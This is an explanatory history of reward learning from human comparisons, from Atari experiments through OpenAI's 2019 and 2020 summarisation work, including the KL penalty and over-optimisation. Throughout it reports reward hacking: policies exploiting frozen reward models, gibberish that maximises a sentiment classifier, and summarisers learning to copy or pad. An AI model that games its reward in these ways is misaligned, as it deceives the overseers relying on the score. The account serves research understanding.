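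The paper also tested comparisons against numerical scores. In one variant, the reward model was trained to predict the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, although an exact total contains more information. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made them hard to predict. On Atari, where the rewards were reduced to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

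Cost was no longer a serious obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and that paying people the US minimum wage to make 5,000 comparisons cost about $36.

### Cloning first, then comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) identified two weaknesses in this method. A policy that starts with random play may never do anything worth comparing. Comparisons also convey little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. People made 750 comparisons an hour, and each choice gives at most one bit, so the maximum is 750 bits an hour. An hour of demonstrated play contains 54,000 actions, each from a set of 18, which could in principle hold about 225,000 bits. The true figure is far lower because each action is easy to guess from the one before,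 but it is still much higher than the figure for comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues began with cloning. They trained the policy on a few episodes of each game played by an expert game tester. An annotator then compared clips of the cloned policy's play, and a reward model was trained on the comparisons. Next they trained the policy with reinforcement learning, collecting new comparisons and updating the reward model throughout. InstructGPT's three stages follow the same order. Ibarz and colleagues also kept an imitation term in the training objective during reinforcement learning, which limited how far the policy could drift, somewhat like the later KL penalty.

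"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) compared four conditions on nine games: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with automatic comparisons. Each automatic comparison paired a clip of the cloned policy with a clip of the expert and marked the expert's as better. Not counting the automatic comparisons, a full run used 6,800 comparisons and the smallest used about 1,100. Most runs used a simulated annotator that judged clips by game score.

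Adding comparisons to demonstrations usually beat imitation alone, but the paper's counts differ. The count is seven of nine games in the abstract and eight in the results section, where Private Eye is the only exception and the advantage held in every condition in six games. In the discussion, the figure of seven applies to runs with about 1,000 comparisons, so the counts may differ because they refer to different amounts of feedback.

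The average scores below are for the fourth condition with full feedback. The last column is for the same learning algorithm with access to the true game score.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
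| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In six of the nine games, the policy still performed well below the human demonstrator it had copied. Ibarz and colleagues count its play in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the demonstrator had played both games rather poorly. The policy could therefore outperform its demonstrator, as the argument for learning a reward predicts, but in most games it did not.

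In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Points are so rare in these games that most pairs of clips contain none, so the simulated annotator could only call them ties. Demonstrations were necessary because they took the policy to parts of the game where clips differed in points. In Q\*bert, a policy trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

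Private Eye was also the game where training on comparisons made the policy much worse, because imitation already worked well there and the reward model had so little information. The automatic comparisons fixed this, presumably because they showed a clear preference for the expert's play where the ordinary comparisons were ties.

Demonstrations could also lower scores. In Enduro, the policy scored about 1,600 with comparisons alone and 1,200 when demonstrations and automatic comparisons were added. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation term during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. How long a policy should imitate demonstrations therefore depends on how good they are.

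### When the reward is wrong

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the combined method with human annotators. Human feedback gave better results than simulated feedback only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The worse results were partly due to simple mistakes, which annotators made in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. These mistakes hurt performance little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

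The remaining failures came from preferences that did not match the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. The reward models had learned what annotators preferred in two-second clips, and maximising that reward over a whole game led to play that nobody wanted.

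Comparisons also convey little about how much better one clip is than another. A consistent annotator will reject a clip worth 10 points whether the alternative is worth 11 or 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model failed to capture how much more the player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. Partly for this reason, the policy never learned to resurface.

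Other failures appeared only when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had been trained on early play and captured only part of the game.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the policies had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

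Policies did not exploit loopholes in the reward model for long while annotators were still giving feedback. Annotators saw clips of the behaviour and could rank them lower, and the next version of the reward model closed the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage uses a frozen reward model, so it depends much more on the KL penalty.

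## The first summarisers trained on human judgements, 2015 to 2019

Researchers trained summarisers by reinforcement learning with a formula as the reward before anyone did so with human judgements. A formula has the same weakness as a frozen reward model, because nobody corrects either during training.

### Word overlap as a reward

The usual formula was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of word-overlap scores that Lin (2004) introduced. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

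The flatmate post shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reference is the human summary, "Flatmate's girlfriend has practically moved in and pays nothing. Ask her for a share, or leave in May?" Summary B, the one most readers would choose, contains 7 of the reference's 18 words and 2 of its 17 adjacent pairs. Now rearrange the reference:

> Flatmate's girlfriend has practically moved in and pays for a share. Ask her, or leave nothing in May?

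This version has all 18 words and 12 of the 17 pairs, so it scores far higher than summary B on both measures, although its main claim is false.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models on scores such as ROUGE because cloning optimises one word at a time, while researchers test the finished text. ROUGE cannot serve as an ordinary training loss because a tiny change to the network usually leaves the output's words unchanged, so the score gives no direction for improvement. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it needs only a score for each finished output.

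Starting from a random policy failed because the policy chose from thousands of words at every step and almost never produced anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started from a cloned policy. They first applied reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each output, then extended it backwards a few words at a time until it covered the whole text.

One of their tasks was to write a news headline from the first sentence of the article. Cloning scored 13.01 on ROUGE-2, and training on ROUGE-2 raised this to 16.22. But it lowered BLEU, a similar overlap score from machine translation, from 8.16 to 5.80. A model trained on BLEU reached a BLEU score of 9.32. Both scores should probably have risen if the ROUGE-trained model's headlines had simply become better.

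Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, also used human ratings. They trained models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, then had five people rate the readability and relevance of each model's summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L raised the ROUGE-1 score from 38.30 for cloning to 41.16, but readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. The reinforcement-learning model's summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the cloned model's, but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Each fragment could add matching words, and the reward did not require complete sentences. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

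To remedy this, they kept a cloning term in the training objective, much as Ibarz and colleagues later did for Atari games. The mixed model had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.87 and the best ratings of the three, at 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. The cloning term restored fluency but did not guarantee accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button article includes a fluent sentence about team mates and 11 races in Bahrain that the article does not support.

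ROUGE could still be a useful reward in a more limited role. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences of an article to include, and a separate network trained by behavioural cloning rewrote them. In a test on 100 articles, people judged the results more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier supervised system. The reward could not damage the grammar because the rewriting network was never trained on ROUGE.

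### ROUGE against human ratings

ROUGE scores averaged over many articles rank summarisation systems in much the same order as people do, so researchers had some reason to trust the metric. But reinforcement learning uses the score of each individual summary, and individual scores can be poor even when their average is reliable.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how poorly ROUGE scores matched human ratings. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had one human reference and four machine summaries, and five people had rated each summary as −1, 0 or 1. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the average human rating was only 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 means no relationship. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L correlated slightly less well.

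High scores matter most in training because the policy learns to produce summaries that receive them. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39 per cent of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE-1 met that standard. For each of the other eleven automatic scores they tested, including versions of BLEU, the share was also below half.

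ROUGE also becomes less useful as summarisers improve. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that it agreed with people's choices about 57 per cent of the time when both summaries came from supervised models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

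Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the same ratings. It used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to turn the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small network to turn those into a score. They left BERT unchanged because they had so little data. Unlike ROUGE, the reward model needs no reference summary.

They tried two ways of training it. One fitted the ratings directly. The other converted the ratings into pairs, ten for each article, and used the same loss as Christiano and colleagues to predict which summary had the higher rating. The pairwise version did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.505 against 0.487 on held-out summaries. Of the summaries it picked out as good, 56 per cent were good. This clearly improved on ROUGE but still left many errors for a policy to exploit.

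Böhm and colleagues tested the reward by using it instead of ROUGE to retrain Chen and Bansal's system to choose sentences. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, and the new version had the higher rating on 75 per cent of the articles, against 15 per cent for the original. Six of the original's 20 summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the new ones. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, even though people preferred the new summaries.

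Böhm and colleagues also used the learned reward in a different system that only copies sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles 2.52 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. This result is harder to interpret because the three systems differed in other ways. Böhm and colleagues also gave theirs a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, and set the size of that bonus by inspecting summaries themselves.

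These tests were small, and the learned reward did not prevent factual errors. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Floyd Mayweather had been late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Reinforcement learning affected only the choice of sentences, so the reward could do little about mistakes the other network made when rewriting them.

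### GPT-2 and four-way choices

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI worked on the same problem at the same time, with a much larger model and far more human data. They used reinforcement learning to train the whole of a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, instead of only a part that selected sentences.

They hired people through the company Scale AI to pick the best of four outputs for each input. To learn from these choices, the reward model needs a four-way version of the formula for pairs. If the four outputs have scores r₁ to r₄, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is

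exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, this gives the first output a probability of about 61 per cent. As with pairs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the output the person chose.

The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer. Ziegler and colleagues scaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the outputs of the starting model. They hoped to use one network for both the reward model and the policy but could not make this work. The policy trained on 2 million outputs and the reward model on at most 60,000 human choices, so a shared network tended to overfit the human data.

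They trained the policy with PPO. For the summarisation tasks, they collected choices while the policy was training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run.

### The KL-penalised reward

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. For an input x and an output y, its reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, ρ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as probable as under the starting model, the penalty is 2.3β. If training has made it less probable, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The average penalty over the policy's outputs is β times the KL divergence from ρ. Ziegler and colleagues took this idea from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue.

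The policy with the highest average reward has an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to give r = β log(π\*/ρ) + β log Z. Putting that into the definition of R gives

R = β log Z − β log(π/π\*)

The average of R over the policy's outputs is therefore β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The policy has no effect on Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero and π equals π\*.

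Suppose the starting model can write only three summaries of a post. It gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2), which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each of these by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the result for three sizes of penalty.

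| | Summary scoring 0 | Summary scoring 1 | Summary scoring 2 | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With β = 1, the optimal policy has an average score of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded values. Always writing the top-scoring summary would raise the score to 2 and the penalty to 2.30, for a total of −0.30, which is worse than the 0.50 from leaving the starting model unchanged.

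The ratio between the probabilities of two summaries changes only if their scores differ. The policy therefore keeps the starting model's tendencies in anything that does not affect the score. A summary the starting model almost never writes needs a very high score to become common.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Without the penalty, they point out, the optimal policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly matched human preferences. Although a reader needs only one summary, they argue that a full range of outputs is useful because it lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and because a model's single most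 probable output is often poor. The same formula later became the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

Real training only approaches this optimum. In a test where a smaller GPT-2 policy continued passages from novels, Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judges with a program trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. After 2 million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the theoretical best, though longer training closed most of the gap.

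Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on that reward produced the same string for different passages, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The review program rated such text 99.97 per cent positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output made the text more varied, but it was still gibberish.

A programming error at OpenAI accidentally tested the penalty by reversing the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have led to incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model kept writing natural English while being trained to get the lowest ratings. Raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

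### Style was easy to learn

Ziegler and colleagues first tried training on human judgements with two simple tasks, continuing a passage from a novel in a happy way or with vivid physical description. When the model was trained on 5,000 choices among four continuations, people preferred its continuations to the starting model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Training on 20,000 choices was not noticeably better. Results were also similar whether people judged only the starting model's outputs or the current outputs of the model being trained.

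Training on human judgements also worked better than training on a formula here. People preferred the model trained on their choices to one trained on the product-review program 77 per cent of the time.

### A model that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles using up to 60,000 human choices. To compare two methods, they had three people pick the better summary for each of 1,024 posts or articles. The table shows how often the majority chose the summary from the model trained by reinforcement learning with 60,000 choices.

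| Alternative | Reddit TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| SFT on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96 per cent of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the model lost to a rule that copies the first three sentences. The model also mostly copied. On Reddit posts, 71 per cent of its sentences were exact copies from the post, and on news articles 98 per cent were.

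The model began 28 per cent of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2 per cent when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues therefore called their models "smart copiers". However, GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any training on human choices, so the reward model may have learned little beyond a preference for copied text.

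One of their examples is a long post by a musician about the singer Emma Blackery. The model skipped the post's introduction and copied the next few sentences almost word for word. The supervised model instead wrote, "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why." This mixes up two statements, since the musician is jealous of Blackery's ability and has no idea why her music is so moving.

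Such mix-ups were common. The researchers checked 30 summaries per method on each dataset and counted those that made only claims the text supported.

| Training | Reddit sentences copied | Reddit summaries accurate | News sentences copied | News summaries accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
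| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the difference between 26 and 8 is too large to be chance. Copying a whole sentence usually keeps it true, but when GPT-2 paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together.

Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model gave summaries mostly in new words and the highest ROUGE-1 score on Reddit posts, 18.4, compared with 17.5 for SFT alone and 16.8 for reinforcement learning alone. But accuracy improved only slightly, from 8 of 30 summaries to 11. It isn't obvious why this version copied so much less, since the two starting models, the supervised model and the original GPT-2, had copied about the same number of Reddit sentences. SFT may have made summaries of several copied sentences in a row much rarer, which would have left fewer such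 summaries to reinforce.

### Why the raters preferred copies

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They instructed people to reject summaries containing information not in the text but did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences by chance. These sentences were usually accurate, so training made copying more common.

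The formula for the optimal policy suggests that even a slight preference could have this effect. On Reddit posts, β was only 0.03. In a simplified case, every summary is either made up entirely of copied sentences or contains none, and the two kinds differ in reward by a fixed amount. For the share of copies to rise from 4 to 71 per cent, the reward model would need to score them only about an eighth of a standard deviation higher.

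Accuracy alone does not explain why people also preferred copied sentences to the human references. The researchers disagreed with that preference, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a summary of the work for general readers, that they found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their other explanation is that people who wanted to work quickly chose the copy, because checking whether a summary is copied is much faster than checking whether it is good.

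Later evidence supports this explanation better for Reddit posts than for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully, and those raters gave low marks to simple copying rules on Reddit posts. On news articles, however, they still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explained part of this preference, but a small advantage remained after adjusting for it.

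Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences to the reference summary. In 13, the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article. The 2019 raters may therefore have been partly right about the news summaries. Some Reddit references were also poor, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which is the full reference for the Emma Blackery post.

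Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same summary out of four. Random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61 per cent of the time and two raters 46 per cent, but a researcher and a rater only 38 per cent. The raters seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', as the shortcut explanation would predict. However, the gap between 46 and 38 per cent is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. For the happy continuations, raters agreed more often with researchers (44 per cent) than with each other (38 per cent).

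This makes the 96 per cent figure hard to use as evidence of quality. People from the same pool supplied the training data and judged the results, so their votes show that the policy learned what they rewarded. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call such an evaluation "perilous".

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, which collecting it during training had made worse. Scale AI usually had to return each judgement within about 30 minutes, so by the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. But people preferred the model trained on judgements of its current outputs to one trained only on judgements of the original GPT-2's summaries for 64 per cent of Reddit posts. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting judgements in large batches and retraining between them. OpenAI did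 this in 2020 and also supervised the raters much more closely.

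## Learning to summarise Reddit posts from human feedback, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the TL;DR task in 2020 with larger models and much better human data. Ziegler and colleagues' models had copied whole sentences, partly, they thought, because raters rewarded copying. Stiennon and colleagues kept largely the same method, and most of their changes concerned the raters.

### Free demonstrations from Reddit

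The data came from a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a TL;DR summary. Stiennon and colleagues kept posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of differences in length. That left 123,169 posts. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a guide to rebuilding the experiment with open software, gives the split as 116,722 posts for training and 6,447 for validation. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

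In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to predict the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. These demonstrations cost OpenAI nothing, but many were mediocre. Raters later scored them for overall quality and gave only 23 per cent the top mark of 7 out of 7.

### Closer work with raters

Stiennon and colleagues collected human judgements in batches, whereas the 2019 team had collected them during training. They sent out a large set of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and used the new models to write summaries for the next batch. This gave them time to check the judgements before any model trained on them.

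OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they gained nothing by rushing. The researchers first read many summaries themselves to work out what they meant by a good one. They then trained the contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room and held one-to-one video calls. The contractors judged how well a summary of at most 48 tokens would convey the post to someone who could not read it.

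The researchers also judged some of the same pairs as the raters. A rater and a researcher chose the same summary 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and two researchers did so 73 ± 4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true for Reddit posts in 2019. Even so, careful people disagreed on about one pair in four, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict a single choice.

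In *on learning to summarize*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist was unimpressed by this part of the work as research. nostalgebraist argued that anyone experienced in labelling data already knew the value of clear guidelines and close contact with annotators, and that OpenAI simply had the money to do it properly. This criticism is fair, but it also suggests that the disappointing summaries of 2019 were not caused by a basic flaw in learning from comparisons.

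### Turning 64,832 comparisons into a score

The main dataset contained 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the supervised model, policies already trained on feedback, the Reddit posters and various simpler systems. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) counted 47 different pairings of sources in the training data that OpenAI released. That data contains 92,858 comparisons, more than OpenAI's 2020 paper reports.

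The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues trained it with the same pairwise loss as in the Atari work, but it gives each whole summary a single score, at the token that marks the summary's end. After training, they shifted the scores so that the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts averaged zero, which means a positive score is above the average for those human-written summaries.

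Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt the whole experiment with open models, give an example. A 22-year-old has lived with a girlfriend for a short time after five years together, has developed feelings for a friend, and asks how to make them go away. Their reward model scored three summaries of the post:

| Writer | What the summary includes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | Feelings for a friend, and the wish to be rid of them | −3.4 |
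| The post's author | A long relationship, falling for someone else, admitting it, and wanting it to stop | −1.7 |
| Model trained with PPO | Five years with the girlfriend, feelings for another person, love for the girlfriend, and being "completely lost" | 2.9 |

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the gaps between these scores that people will prefer the PPO summary to the author's about 99 per cent of the time, and the supervised model's to the author's about 15 per cent of the time. The first figure is probably too high. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models were more accurate when the gap was larger, but the predicted probabilities did not match the actual rates well.

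They were also puzzled that the reward models did well on choices with a confidence rating of 1, which they took to be the least confident. Their largest model matched 79.5 per cent of these choices and 76.5 per cent of those rated 9, but only 58 to 59 per cent of those rated 4 or 6. The scale probably ran from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was, with doubt in the middle. If so, the reward model was most accurate where people were most certain.

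### PPO with a separate value network

A summary receives one score, after its last token, so PPO uses a value network to estimate how much each token contributed to it. The value network predicts the final reward from an unfinished summary. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.6 when the policy adds "pays nothing" to the flatmate summary, PPO makes those words more probable in that position, and if the prediction falls, PPO makes them less probable.

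In the 2019 system, the policy and the value network shared most of their parameters. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates to the value predictions could damage the policy early in training. They initialised the value network from the reward model, which already contained much of what the value network needed. The drawback was that training now involved four large networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the fixed supervised model used for the KL penalty.

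Each run used 1 million summaries. Since there were 116,722 training posts, Huang and colleagues inferred that the policy went through them about eight and a half times. They also suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that did not end within 48 tokens, as in the 2019 work. This would avoid using the reward model on unfinished text, which it had never learned to score, and would teach the policy to stop in time.

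The reward model stayed frozen throughout each run. nostalgebraist found it odd that this worked, because Christiano and colleagues had reported bizarre behaviour when they collected all their comparisons before training. A commenter on the post suggested that the KL penalty, which the 2017 method lacked, explained why it worked. Collecting comparisons in batches probably helped too. By the last batch, raters had judged summaries from several earlier policies, so the reward model had already trained on some of the kinds of summaries that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

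### Results against the authors' summaries

Raters chose between each model's summaries and the ones the Reddit posters had written. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half the time. A supervised model with about 12 billion parameters came fairly close, winning 43 per cent of the time. Models trained on human feedback won 61 per cent of the time with 1.3 billion parameters and about 70 per cent with 6.7 billion.

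Training on comparisons had therefore produced a model that wrote better summaries than the people who wrote its demonstrations, whereas the Atari policies had outperformed their demonstrators in only a few games. It also improved quality more than a tenfold increase in model size did. However, the demonstrations were ordinary Reddit users' hurried summaries of their own posts, and they were not very good.

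Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models did better than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score for 45 per cent of its summaries, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size. OpenAI acknowledged that its models' summaries could still be inaccurate and were probably not yet at human level, since the human summaries in the test were not the best people can write.

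### How much of the gain was length

Part of the gain in coverage came from writing more. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write almost up to the 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often raters would have preferred each model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own if both had been the same length. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, this adjustment lowered the win rate from 70 to about 65 per cent. Length explained roughly a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

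It is unclear whether that third should count. A summary that uses 45 of its 48 tokens can mention both the doubled electricity bill and the lease, while one that uses 25 has to leave something out. Raters were asked to judge how much of the post a summary conveyed, but someone skimming a hundred posts may be better served by the shorter one. Human judgements can't settle this unless the instructions specify what the summary is for.

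The reward model exaggerated the preference for longer summaries, though. In one test, people made small edits that improved a summary, and other people then compared the two versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the second group chose the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. A policy trained on that reward can therefore score higher by adding words that readers do not want. The 48-token limit on summaries kept the damage small here.

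### News articles

Stiennon and colleagues then tested the Reddit-trained models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. The articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored nearly as well as a supervised model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. When adjusted for length, its ratings were higher than those of the human reference summaries.

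Raters preferred the Reddit-trained model's news summaries to the reference summaries, but this is weak evidence by itself because they also preferred an article's first three sentences to the references. The model nearly matched one trained on news, which is better evidence that it learned something from the feedback about summaries in general and not just about relationship posts.

The reward model also transferred to news summaries, although it had never trained on comparisons of them. The larger version agreed with raters on 66.5 per cent of pairs, almost the same as the 66.9 per cent agreement between raters.

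### What the reward model learned

After the 2019 models learned to copy text, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their new reward models responded to meaning. People preferred summaries with small improvements to the unedited versions 84.1 per cent of the time. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 79.4 per cent of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion did so 82.8 per cent of the time.

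They also swapped the roles of the people in a summary. For the flatmate post, this might give "Girlfriend's flatmate has practically moved in", which describes a different situation in nearly the same words. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, could hardly distinguish the two. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher in 92.9 per cent of cases, and the larger one did so in 97.2 per cent.

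Such tests are easier than evaluating summaries during training, when the reward model has to score new mistakes that a policy has learned to phrase well. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a poster's mother woke them with a loud television, so they took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat with enough bass to shake the walls, and the mother turned off the internet. The PPO model's summary had the mother shaking the walls and left out the revenge. The reward model gave it 1.331 and gave the author's accurate summary 1.336. This is one case, from a different reward model than OpenAI's, but the error is the kind of role swap that the 2020 reward models detected reliably in the direct test.

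To compare the effects of more data and larger models, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 takes eight times the human work and raises accuracy by roughly 3 points.

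### The point where more reward made summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a policy too strongly for the reward. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, so that each could move further from the supervised model. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the Reddit posters.

The summaries improved at first as the policies moved away from their starting point. As the policies moved further, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries even more, but the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell. By the end, summaries with higher predicted reward were worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. OpenAI found that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1 per cent of the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Above that level,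 the reward model had probably seen too few judged summaries of such quality to make reliable predictions. The exact turning point does not apply to the main results, because this experiment used an earlier reward model.

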